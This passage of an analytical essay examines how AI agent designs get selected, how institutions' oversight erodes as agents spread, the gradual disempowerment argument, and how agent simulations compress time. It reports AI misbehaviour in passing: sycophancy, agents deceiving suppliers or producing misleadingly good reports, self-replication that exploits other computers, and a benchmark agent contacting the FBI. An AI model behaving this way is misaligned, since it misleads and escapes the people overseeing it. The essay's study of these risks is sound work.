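Boudry and Friederich respond with examples from the history of dangerous technologies. Airlines compete for passengers, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and accidents are expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early warnings that competition between providers would erode standards. They concede that AI may be harder to regulate, since a general-purpose system can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor or an aircraft, and engineers understand its inner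 workings less well.

These cases support a narrower conclusion than either side draws. Selection works against a harmful trait when the people choosing can see the trait and are harmed by it themselves, as with plane crashes. At the purchasing firm, an agent that overpays will probably lose its contract. An agent that gets low prices by lying to suppliers about rival bids may have its contract renewed, because the suppliers lose the money and the firm records only the price.

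OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was subject to both kinds of selection. Users' approval favored the flattering version. OpenAI deliberately removed it within days, but only after release and only because the flattery was obvious.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. In their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeding can fail too, because people will only be able to judge complex systems by their behavior, and behavioral tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

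The purchasing firm illustrates this objection. Suppose one agent design makes a disastrous order once in 50,000 interactions. A four-hour run of ten agents covers 2,400 interactions and would miss the failure about 95 percent of the time. If the firm gave all its agents this design, it would see about 144 such orders in 180 days. Until the first one happens, the firm has no record that counts against the design, so the design can spread on its other merits.

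Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes the risk but replies that people bred dogs for millennia by their visible traits, with no knowledge of genetics. He also rejects the claim that AI systems deceive people for their own ends, arguing that a deployed language model gains nothing from deception, whereas a deceptive animal gains offspring. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's point that AI development selects among parameters, architectures and training procedures, not among whole systems trying to survive.

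This is a good argument against expecting agents with a drive to dominate, but a weaker one against the spread of deception as a behavior. If the firm renews the design whose reports look best, a design that produces misleadingly good reports will gain contracts whether or not anything inside it aims at renewal. Selection under the Price equation requires only a correlation between the trait and the growth factor.

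The disagreement about ecosystems is smaller than it looks. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues cite preprints from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They add that this copying did not yet result from evolution, and Boudry thinks today's systems are far from that stage.

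Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but want measurable limits so that regulators can tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls. Obvious candidates from the calculations above would be the number of cycles per year, the growth advantage per cycle, and the share of copies that no person approved.

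### Coding agents that revise themselves

Agents most often change their own design in programming, because tests give quick feedback. Zhou and colleagues describe the process as a loop. The agent works on a task, and an update procedure uses the record of its actions and their results to propose a new version of the agent. A rule then determines whether the new version replaces the old one.

When an agent updates itself, selection is between two candidates, the old version and the new one. This selection is only as good as the rule for accepting updates, and Zhou and colleagues find that evaluations still focus mostly on whether an agent solved individual tasks. An agent that passes a test after updating itself may have benefited from a second attempt or from having seen a similar task. To show that the update helped, researchers have to compare the updated agent with a frozen copy of the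 old one, under the same conditions and on tasks that neither has seen. A program that improves another program through thousands of trials counts as a self-evolving agent only if it also changes itself and reuses the change.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CODESKILL*, ran a comparison of this kind. They trained a small model, based on Qwen3.5-4B, to manage a library of skills for a separate coding agent whose weights stayed fixed. It works in three steps:

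1. It reads records of the agent's past attempts and writes new skills, either for whole tasks or for recurring events such as a particular error message.
2. It revises existing skills when new attempts reveal missing cases or failures.
3. It compares each candidate with similar skills in the library, then adds it, merges it with one of them or drops it.

Across three programming benchmarks, the agent solved an average of about 40 percent of tasks with the managed library and about 29 percent without skills. The best competing method of extracting skills or memories reached about 35 percent. One benchmark was not used in training, and Li and colleagues tested on held-out tasks from the other two.

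Rewarding the manager for skills that helped was harder, because an agent can succeed without following the skill it received. Li and colleagues therefore ran the agent with and without each new skill and weighted the difference in results by how closely the agent had followed the skill, which another model judged. During training, decisions to add or drop a skill were rewarded only on the judging model's opinion of their quality, so the manager could learn to favor skills that look useful over ones that help.

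The experiment measures the benefit of a selected library, and it is good evidence that a design can improve while its model stays the same. It doesn't measure competition between agent designs, because one manager makes all the choices for one agent and a failed skill uses only some of the developer's computing time. It also can't give a rate for the purchasing firm, which would have to wait for real orders to find out which skills worked.

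### Strategies inherited over generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an experiment closer to the replicator equation. Over several generations, groups of agents played a game in which they could give up resources to help others, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Each group used a single model, and they ran each condition with five random seeds.

Groups running Claude cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at about 70 percent and declined, and Gemini groups were the least cooperative and the most erratic, often falling below 60 percent. The same selection procedure produced different results depending on the model. All three models are from 2024, and their successors may behave differently.

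This experiment tests selection, since strategies that earned more had more descendants. But an average over the generations also includes any changes new agents made when adopting an old strategy. A control in which later agents inherited strategies at random would show how much of the decline in the GPT-4 groups came from selection. The strategies were also free to copy, and no agent had a contract that ran until the end of the quarter. The experiment shows the direction in which a given inheritance rule pushes a given model, but not how many months the change would take.

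### Turnover among models and products

Records of which models people use cover real deployments over long periods, but they mix selection with other causes. Each of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o replaced the previous version for everyone, so a usage chart would show a complete switch to the new version even though customers had not chosen it over the old one. The only selection happened earlier, in the tests OpenAI used to decide what to release.

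New customers can have a similar effect. Suppose a model has 600 of 1,000 customers and none of them leave, while 2,000 newcomers all choose a rival that came with their office software. The model's share falls from 60 to 20 percent, and the replicator equation would show a sixfold difference in growth. That difference is real, but it may be due to a sales agreement rather than any trait of the model.

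A list of the best model in each month shows how quickly developers improve on each other. It doesn't show whether users switch models, because a model can lose first place and keep all its users.

Hendrycks uses web browsers, which have a longer record, as an example of evolution outside biology. Microsoft's Internet Explorer was protected because some websites required it and users couldn't remove it. As the web changed, people ran into more and more broken pages and switched to other browsers. Microsoft issued the final version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

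In the browser case, selection occurred when users compared browsers available at the same time and left the one that worked badly. Protection from selection kept a worse product in use for years, and copying between rivals spread Chrome's technology into a competitor's product. Hendrycks notes that browsers change weekly through small repairs and yearly through larger ones, while the whole development took a few decades.

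Agents may change faster than browsers, since a firm can switch its agents to another model by changing a setting. To find out whether selection is driving the change, the firm would need to run several designs side by side and record which agents it renewed, which ones the provider updated, and how each behaved before and after.

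## Changes in the rules and habits of institutions that use agents

The purchasing firm's staff and rules can also change while its agents stay the same. In the first week, a buyer may read every order an agent proposes. By the fourth month, she may read one in five. The finance department may by then have moved money from hiring to software, while the purchasing manual may still describe a firm where people place all the orders.

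People outside an institution also adjust to its use of agents. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that screens job applications. Applicants rewrite their resumes, recruiters change their criteria and personnel departments revise their procedures, so the software is soon working in a different situation from the one its developers prepared it for. The paper argues that a developer can update an AI system in days, while new skills, routines and laws take weeks, months or years. It is a position paper and doesn't measure how long any particular adjustment took.

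### Four ways a rule can change

Political scientists have a vocabulary for how institutions change without a crisis or a big reform. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen set it out in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen developed it in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). In this vocabulary, "drift" has a narrower meaning than in research on models or memory.

| Type | What happens to the rule | Example at the purchasing firm |
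|---|---|---|
| Displacement | A new rule replaces it | The firm abolishes its requirement of three quotes per order and lets agents negotiate with one supplier |
| Layering | It stays, and a new rule joins it | The firm keeps its manual and adds a page on orders placed by agents |
| Drift | The text stays the same, but circumstances change its effect | Managers must review orders "with due care." Agents double the number of orders, and due care shrinks to a glance |
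| Conversion | People put it to a new use | A manager's signature, once a check on the order, now mainly gives auditors a person to hold responsible |

Mahoney and Thelen expect the type of institutional change to depend on whether opponents can block a change and how much freedom people have in applying the rule. If opponents can block it, a strict rule tends to gain additions, while the effects of a loose one tend to drift as circumstances change. If they can't, reformers tend to replace a strict rule and put a loose one to new uses.

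A simulation that records only the text of its rules, such as the constitutions that agents amend in simulated towns, can show displacement and layering. It will miss drift and conversion unless it also measures what people do under the rules.

### How unread orders become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttles came home safely, and engineers and managers gradually classified the damage as an acceptable risk, judging each new flaw against those they had already accepted.

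A manager at the purchasing firm could go through the same process. Suppose she receives 50 orders a day, one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and a month has 20 working days. In the first month, she approves ten orders a day without reading them. If nothing goes wrong, she doubles the number, and after another month without problems she doubles it again.

| Month | Orders approved unread per day | Chance of a month without a bad unread order | Chance of none since the start |
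|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 20 | 67% | 55% |
| 3 | 40 | 45% | 25% |

By the end of the third month, a quarter of such managers would be approving four-fifths of their orders without reading them, and would not yet have seen a bad result. More managers would be in this position if bad orders took months to discover.

A computer can run this calculation instantly. The hard part is knowing how a person reacts to a quiet month, and the doubling rule is invented. Hendrycks also expects checks to loosen over quiet months but doesn't give a rate.

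### Code review after a productivity target

The most detailed measurements of people checking less come from programming. Programmers submit their changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before they are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

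He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person started using AI tools, relative to co-workers whose use did not change in the same months. Little of the gain came from the announcement. Output rose about 12 percent when a developer first used the tools and kept rising with further use. The company approached its target only in the tenth month.

Output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after a developer adopted the tools, 1.55 times after six months and 1.99 times after nine. A straight line through the first two figures would predict 1.59 at nine months, so extrapolating from a six-month study would have underestimated the increase. Better models came out during the same period, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of the models from the effect of the developers' growing experience.

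By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI tools were writing about 90 percent of them. It had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
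| human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Almost all of the fall in the share of pull requests reviewed by people was in reviews with comments. However, the number of pull requests that people commented on rose, because there were 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. If the shares in the table refer to the same two periods, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the number with a written comment rose from 39 to 65 and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99.

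The decline in human review is well documented, but the evidence that agents caused it is less direct. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. The AI-written ones also drew about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merging, so reviewers were not simply approving them without scrutiny. Reviewers had more work than they could handle, and late in the study the company began to approve some changes automatically.

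This pattern would fit drift, since the reviewers' task stayed the same while its circumstances changed. It would also fit normalization of deviance, because the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so reviewers saw no obvious harm. But reviewers in the study were not asked why they commented less. Counting reversals also misses slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

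Evidence from elsewhere is mixed:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organizations with AI projects. Human review of pull requests without traceable AI use stayed at about 80 percent from early 2024. The rate for those with traceable AI use was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. A few prolific contributors may therefore account for it.
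- In open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without an explicit review.
- *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review than human-written code. He and colleagues found no difference in rounds.

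Cause and effect can also run in the other direction. In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers suggested that a growing number of pull requests had led them to review code with AI. So a firm may add an automated check because its people can no longer keep up, then rely on that check when deciding how many people it needs.

Spending changed even faster than review. The average developer's monthly use of Claude Code, one of the two main tools, rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026. The company had no spending limit. With one, someone would have had to approve the twentyfold increase, and that decision might have affected the results. The researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average.

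### New projects take up agents faster than old ones

Most organizations are changing more slowly than that company. Two publications from August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, discuss the US Census Bureau's survey of firms. The share of firms using AI, measured with the same survey question, rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace, it would rise three percentage points over the 180 days covered by a simulation. The figure counts firms that use AI of any kind, whether or not they changed any of their rules.

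Adoption is much faster where there is nothing to replace. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) cites estimates that coding agents were used in nearly 30 percent of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in early 2026, and in 76 percent of new projects. At the company with the productivity target, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections created since 2022. The estimate for older collections was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

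This is a problem for simulations that start with new characters, new rules and empty memories. They resemble a new project, while the purchasing firm has an old manual, long-standing suppliers and staff who learned to buy without agents. Its habits will probably change more slowly than a simulated town's because the town has none of these.

### Written rules about AI

Open-source projects keep a public record of changes to their rules. Hora and colleagues searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found rules on AI-assisted contributions in 245 (12 percent). They added 36 well-known projects and organizations, for a total of 281 policies. Of these, 83.3 percent permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9 percent forbid it; 67.3 percent require a high level of human involvement, such as testing the code and being able to explain it.

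They also traced the history of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, eight from 2025 and 84 from 2026. Maintainers, the people who run a project, had already revised 51 percent of the files. The 92 files had 196 recorded versions in total, so the revised ones had changed a little more than twice on average. Common reasons for the revisions were to tighten quality controls, clarify what contributors must disclose and hold a person accountable for each contribution.

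These files are mostly an example of layering, because they add rules on AI to existing contribution guidelines. The Developer Certificate of Origin, an older document with which contributors vouch for their right to submit a change, is an example of drift. It is based on the assumption that a patch has a human author who understands it, and its wording can stay the same while that assumption stops being true.

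The role of AI is much clearer in these rules than in the review figures, because the rules mention it. The software project PocketBase temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders, citing "recent LLM spam". Institutions may still have other motives for an AI-related rule. The Linux kernel's maintainers dropped a requirement to name the model used, because they did not want to advertise commercial products.

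It is harder to say whether the rules are becoming stricter. Earlier in the year, Hora (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found that 78 percent of 118 policies allowed AI-assisted contributions. The later study's figure of 83.3 percent may be higher only because that study covered more projects and searched more kinds of files. Individual projects tightened their policies during the same months, so the share of policies that allow AI-assisted contributions may have risen while the typical revision made the rules stricter.

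A rule can also change in one step. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. A rewritten version took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

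This change is displacement, and it has a known date and a published text. The reported motive was competition, and these reports don't attribute the change to the agents Anthropic uses. A 180-day simulation that started in January 2026 with the old policy would have had the wrong rule for about two-thirds of its length, even if it represented the agents accurately.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

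Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many small changes of this kind could add up to a permanent loss of human influence. Their argument is a feedback loop:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and participation.
2. Companies and governments hand more of this work to AI, because those that do so gain an advantage over those that don't.
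3. Institutions that depend less on people have less reason to serve their interests.
4. People with less income and influence are less able to reverse the change. A loss in one area also weakens them in others, for example when companies that need few workers shape the law.

The loop can occur even if every AI system obeys its owner. At the purchasing firm, it could begin with a decision not to replace a buyer who retires. The remaining buyers negotiate less and lose practice, which makes the agents look better by comparison and the next vacancy easier to leave unfilled.

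In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that reinforces the loss of human control, although people who lose work or control also organize against it. He cites the Luddites, who destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect a global loss, but Jedlička expects different outcomes in the European Union, the United States and China, whose laws and labor protections differ.

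Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, so resistance does not guarantee a reversal. But the open-source policies are small examples of the corrective feedback he describes, since maintainers who received too many poor contributions restricted them. The company with the productivity target instead responded to overload with more automation. Which kind of feedback is stronger may depend on whether the overloaded people can change the rules. Maintainers write their own project's rules, whereas the company's reviewers worked toward a target that somebody else had set.

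In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter doubted that the loop could do great harm if developers found a cheap way to make each AI system follow its user's intentions. The commenter reasoned that people would ask their AI what was coming and how to avoid bad outcomes. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by one of the paper's authors, replies that even perfectly loyal assistants may fail to solve problems that require many people to cooperate. For example, if several regions in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might stop the race or find cleverer ways to continue it. The author is uncertain, and thinks the disagreement depends mainly on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together.

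Other commenters expect power to concentrate among a few people. They argue that AI-run companies would still have human shareholders, who would receive the profits and could replace the AI. A defender of the paper answered that shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and that one executive who notices a harmful practice can't stop it if every competitor has adopted it.

The argument gives a direction of change and a mechanism, but neither side estimates how many years each cycle of the loop takes.

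### Few occasions, each with a large effect

While the purchasing firm's agents handle their 7.2 million interactions, the people who could change its formal rules meet on only a few occasions.

| Occasion | Number in 180 days |
|---|---|
| Weekly team meeting | about 26 |
| Monthly review | 6 |
| Quarterly budget meeting | 2 |
| Renewal of a yearly contract | 0 or 1 |

With only two budget meetings, chance effects do not average out, and the outcome may depend on who attended or which invoice arrived that morning. Running the simulation many times would give a range of outcomes, but the accuracy of that range would depend on the assumptions about how the people in the meetings decide.

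A single event can also fix a rule for decades. Jedlička writes that the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War, and that the Union's victory sped up the adoption of one standard. Someone simulating railway companies competing on price and speed would have had no reason to include the war. For the purchasing firm, such an event could be a court ruling on who is liable for an order that an agent placed. Experimenters can add such a ruling to a simulation and study the reaction, but they cannot use the simulation to estimate how likely the ruling is or when it will come.

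Habits change more gradually than formal rules, but how fast they change depends on facts about people that aren't true of a language model. Trivedi and colleagues mention pilots whose flying skills decline when they rely heavily on autopilot. Similarly, a buyer who stops negotiating may lose the skill over months. A model playing that buyer wouldn't lose it this way, because its weights don't change during the run.

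### Simulated staff and real staff

Agents playing human roles are most useful for studying what people say to each other under fixed rules. They can play a new employee who misreads the manual, or a supplier who looks for a way around it. This can expose an ambiguous rule or a missing step within hours, before real staff have to work with it.

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a simulation of the crowd at a graduation ceremony, developed with a university's emergency preparedness team over about 16 months, from May 2024 to August 2025. The simulation grew to 13,000 agents, which moved around and passed on messages during simulated emergencies. The team used the results to improve volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning, but did not treat them as forecasts.

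The agents simulated only the crowd, and real people changed the institution's rules. Before the project, the team usually adopted the previous year's plan and improved it using its own judgment. It also wrote a report after each major event. The team came to trust the simulation gradually, starting with scenarios whose results it could check against reality. What it wanted from the simulation changed as its priorities shifted. A crowd simulation lasting a few hours does not include these changes in the team's trust and priorities, although they were what altered the institution.

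Simulations with role-playing agents cannot reproduce the consequences that make people keep or change a rule. A prompt can tell a model that it is a manager who has approved 4,000 orders and is tired of reading them, but the response will reflect how the model's training text describes tired managers. The simulated manager cannot lose a job, answer to a court or run out of money. The same limit applies to war games in which models play governments. Trivedi and colleagues also point out that an arrangement works only while the people involved accept it as legitimate. If agents accept a rule because they were instructed to, that is no evidence that employees would accept it.

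Experimenters can still take habits from real records and use them as settings. For example, a simulated manager could comment on 39 percent of orders in one run and 21 percent in another, the shares that He and colleagues measured for code at the start and end of their study. Comparing the two runs would show how reduced checking affects the number of bad orders that get through. Somebody would have to observe the firm's managers to find out how many months it takes to move from one level to the other.

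## Compressing months into simulated calendars

Time compression makes a simulation's calendar run faster than real time. The compression ratio is simulated time divided by real time. Akkil and colleagues ran Emergence World at a ratio of 1. Fitting the purchasing firm's 180 days into six hours would require a ratio of 720.

Skipping idle time provides only a small part of the compression, because 25 days of work remain. Faster model calls also help, but past a certain point the experimenters have to leave out interactions.

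| Measure taken | Wall-clock time for 180 days | Total compression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | 1 |
| Skip idle time | 25 days | 7.2 |
| Also reduce each interaction to one ten-second call | 100 hours | 43 |
| Also leave out 94% of the interactions | 6 hours | 720 |

In six hours, an agent can make 2,160 calls of ten seconds each, enough for 6 percent of its 36,000 interactions if each needs only one call. Most need several, so the actual share would be lower.

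Researchers compress time in three main ways, and often combine them. The clock can jump from one event to the next, one model call can represent a week or month, or a summary can replace the detailed simulation of a period.

### A clock that jumps between events

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a language model a simulated vending machine to run. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Each tool call moves the clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool. When there is nothing to do, the agent can skip to the next morning, when it learns what sold overnight and which emails arrived.

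A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took 5 to 10 real hours and about 25 million tokens. The longest, by OpenAI's o3-mini, reached simulated day 222. If it took the usual number of hours, simulated time passed 530 to 1,070 times faster than real time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, though its worst run ended at $476 with no sales. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended. o3-mini did well at first, but around day 150 it spent long periods waiting for the next day without ordering anything, and its net worth fell, which a one-month simulation would have missed. These models are from early 2025 or before, so the dollar figures are a poor guide to how current models would do.

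Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when the context window filled up. Some failures involved misjudging the simulated calendar. In the shortest Sonnet run, the agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived and tried to restock the machine with them. It then declared the business closed, and when the daily fee kept being charged, it tried to contact the FBI.

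A simulated clock that jumps ahead makes it harder to interpret when an agent fails. An agent that waits a lot reaches day 150 after fewer messages than one that constantly checks its stock. If both fail on day 150, the cause could be the number of days, the number of messages or the waiting.

A simulation can skip ahead without harm if nothing important happens in the gap, or if a formula can calculate what happens. In Vending-Bench, a formula calculates each day's sales from the price, the weekday, the month and the weather. GPT-4o sets customers' price sensitivity for each product once, and the software reuses that value throughout the run. So customers never get tired of a product, even though a 222-day run includes 222 days of rent and stock movements.

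Later systems use similar clocks. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year and has a version with several competing agents. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays several weeks of recorded events, and an agent sees only what was visible by the simulated date. The simulated clock advances only when the agent waits, so thinking takes no simulated time. This is reasonable for agents that act a few times a week, but it would give a purchasing agent bidding against a rival an unrealistic advantage.

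### One decision for a whole month

*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for social science simulations in which the researcher chooses how much time a step represents. At each step, the software updates the environment with scheduled events and news. Every simulated person or firm sees the part of the environment that concerns it and chooses one action. The software then applies all the actions together.

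| Study on the platform | Simulated population | Length of a step | Steps | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on social media | 1,000 users | 12 hours | 14 | 7 days |
| Consumer confidence | 250,000 households | 1 month | 75 | 6.3 years |
| Purchasing managers' index | 300 firms | 1 month | 54 | 4.5 years |
| Car market shares | 600 consumers | 1 month | 41 | 3.4 years |

Agents can decide in parallel within a step, but the steps must run in order. At ten seconds per monthly step and with enough computers, the 75 months of household decisions would take under 13 minutes, more than 200,000 times faster than real time. The cost comes from the number of decisions, which would be 18.75 million if the model answered separately for every household. The platform can reduce the cost by grouping similar agents and deciding for them in batches.

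Each simulated household answers once a month, which suits a consumer confidence index fairly well because the real index comes from a monthly survey. The platform also supplies each month's real statistics and news as they stood at the time, so the model doesn't have to generate the slow changes in the economy. The households themselves change little. Each has a fixed description and, by default, remembers its last eight actions. Eight actions cover four days in the social media study's 12-hour steps and eight months in monthly steps, so changing the step length also changes how far back the agents remember.

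Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared the three monthly studies with official figures but ran each only once. They recommend comparing the simulated path with the real one using measures that depend on the order of the steps. A six-year average could be right even if the model put every rise and fall in the wrong year.

The platform can also copy a run partway through. It replays the recorded actions up to a chosen step without calling the model, then continues with a changed environment. For the purchasing firm, experimenters could simulate 90 days once and continue from there with and without a new spending limit. They would need several continuations with the limit and several without it, because two copies can diverge by chance.

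### Summaries in place of weeks

*Agentopia* (2026) simulates 100 agents living together for ten years. The agents plan their weeks, arrange to meet, keep diaries and revise their own character profiles once a year. Each agent receives a score, called life reward, for how well its life is going, and the researchers used the highest-scoring experiences to train the underlying model. The trained model did 15.6 percent better on a role-playing test.

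One ten-year run of *Agentopia* used 13.7 billion tokens in 567,000 model calls, which would cost $13,700 at $1 per million tokens. Spread evenly, the calls come to about 11 per agent per simulated week, so most of the week exists only as a line in a plan or a diary entry. The better test score shows that the model learned something useful for playing characters, but it is not evidence that the simulation resembled ten years of anyone's life. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) lists limits that Agentopia's developers acknowledge, including that agents take turns instead of perceiving events in real time and get social feedback from AI models instead of people.

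Luo (2026), in *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, rebuilt the system on one graphics card, with five agents and a model of eight billion parameters. A simulated year took 33 to 40 hours, a compression of roughly 220 to 260. In the original, an old diary entry drops out of the agent's context unless the agent has copied it into its notes. Luo added automatic summaries in three layers:

1. The software keeps complete records of the latest five weeks.
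2. The model condenses each older week into about 200 words.
3. It later condenses blocks of these summaries into entries of about 50 words.

Two runs completed the year. The third stopped in week 51 because the text sent to the model exceeded the context limit despite the summaries. Luo checked that the software had written every expected summary, but didn't test whether the agents could recall anything from them. This omission matters because in AgingBench, agents that relied on a running summary had lost most of the planted facts by session 50. Chen and colleagues also warn that summarizing between steps, which lets a long task fit in a short context, can introduce errors.

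Luo also tried two ways of dividing the day. With one solo activity per day, as in the original, 57.6 percent of the activity descriptions in a ten-week run were exact copies of earlier ones. With four blocks per day, the figure was 10.1 percent, though more records had missing parts. The comparison is rough because there was only one run of each kind and the second produced 2.7 times as many records. Still, repeated days are a serious problem for a simulation of slow change, because fifty-two weeks of nearly identical days contain much less than a year of experience.

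A busy agent's week is harder to summarize than a simulated neighbor's. The purchasing agent has 1,400 interactions a week, so a 200-word summary has one word for every seven interactions. Experimenters could save more time by simulating one day per month and asking the model to write what happened on the other 29, but the model would probably leave out rare events. If a misleading reward occurs once in 5,000 interactions, as in the earlier example, the 5,800 skipped interactions would contain 1.2 such rewards on average. The experimenters would have to draw these events at random and insert them. Projective integration instead calculates the change over the skipped days from measured rates.

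### Ratios that the compression changes

Suppose the six-hour run keeps the firm's calendar. The simulated agents still summarize their notes every night, and a manager still checks each agent's work once a week. But each agent now has 12 interactions a day instead of 200, so each scheduled event draws on far fewer interactions.

| Interactions per agent for each | At the firm | In the six-hour run | Effect in the six-hour run |
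|---|---|---|---|
| nightly memory summary | 200 | 12 | each summary has less to leave out |
| weekly check by a manager | 1,400 | 84 | errors have less time to spread |
| monthly review of designs | 6,000 | 360 | luck has more influence on which design wins |
| retraining | 18,000 | 1,080 | the new model learns from a smaller sample |

**Memory.** The simulated agent will seem to remember well, because a summary of 12 interactions can mention nearly all of them. Experimenters could match the firm's ratio by summarizing after every 200 interactions, but then the run would contain only 11 summaries instead of 180. If each rewrite loses one percent of the details, 90 percent would survive the run, compared with 16 percent at the firm. The run has too few interactions to match both the number of summaries and the amount of text each one covers.

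**Human checks.** If one in every 5,000 interactions gives a misleading reward, an agent at the firm has a 24 percent chance of meeting one between two weekly checks. In the compressed run, the chance is under 2 percent, and anything that goes wrong affects an average of 42 interactions before the next check, compared with 700 at the firm. A researcher could conclude that weekly checks are enough, even though the simulated manager checked 17 times as often per interaction.

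A monthly review at the firm, with five agents per design and the approval rates from the earlier example (50 and 52.5 percent), would compare 30,000 orders per design and almost always favor the better design. The compressed review compares 1,800 orders per design and favors the worse one 7 percent of the time.

The Gaussian retraining loop loses variety 17 times as fast when its sample is 17 times smaller. Compression therefore exaggerates the danger of retraining, but it hides the dangers in memory and supervision, so no single correction factor can fix all of these results.

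Combining interactions into one call doesn't solve the problem either. If one call decides on 17 orders, the manager sees the right number of orders, but one misread rule produces 17 bad orders instead of one. The agent also makes only a seventeenth of the decisions that could change its memory. With the half-life of 5,500 interactions calculated earlier, a persona would keep 76 percent of its fidelity in the compressed run but only one percent at the firm.

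Running all 36,000 interactions at ten seconds each takes 100 hours and keeps every ratio, so it is the obvious choice for a laboratory that has the time. A laboratory with only six hours can keep the ratios and describe the result as 11 days of work. It could instead give up the full calendar and study one process, for example by starting agents with a large memory and simulating the week between two checks.

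### A conversation that stands for a year

Compression also raises a problem that more computing time wouldn't solve. A conversation takes minutes, and it is unclear what a model does when one conversation has to represent a month. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) make this objection in *Too Human to Model* with a thought experiment based on the Bass model, a standard description of how new products spread.

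In the agent-based version of the Bass model, one step often represents a year. Each year, a person who hasn't bought the product may buy it because of advertising, with probability p, or because of neighbors, with probability q times the share of neighbors who already own it. If p = 0.01, q = 0.15 and a fifth of the neighbors own it, the chance of buying that year is about 4 percent.

Zeng and colleagues replace the rule with language models playing characters such as Novy, who loves gadgets, and Stony, who distrusts them. They follow the consequences:

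1. The two can talk only once a year, so a few minutes of dialogue have to account for a year's change of mind. Simulating all their real conversations would cost too much and produce mostly trivial text.
2. The talk could go on forever or drift to the weather, so the modeler limits its length and tells the characters to discuss the product.
3. To get a decision, the modeler can give the characters criteria such as how many friends have bought the product. But a simple rule could apply those criteria without any conversation.

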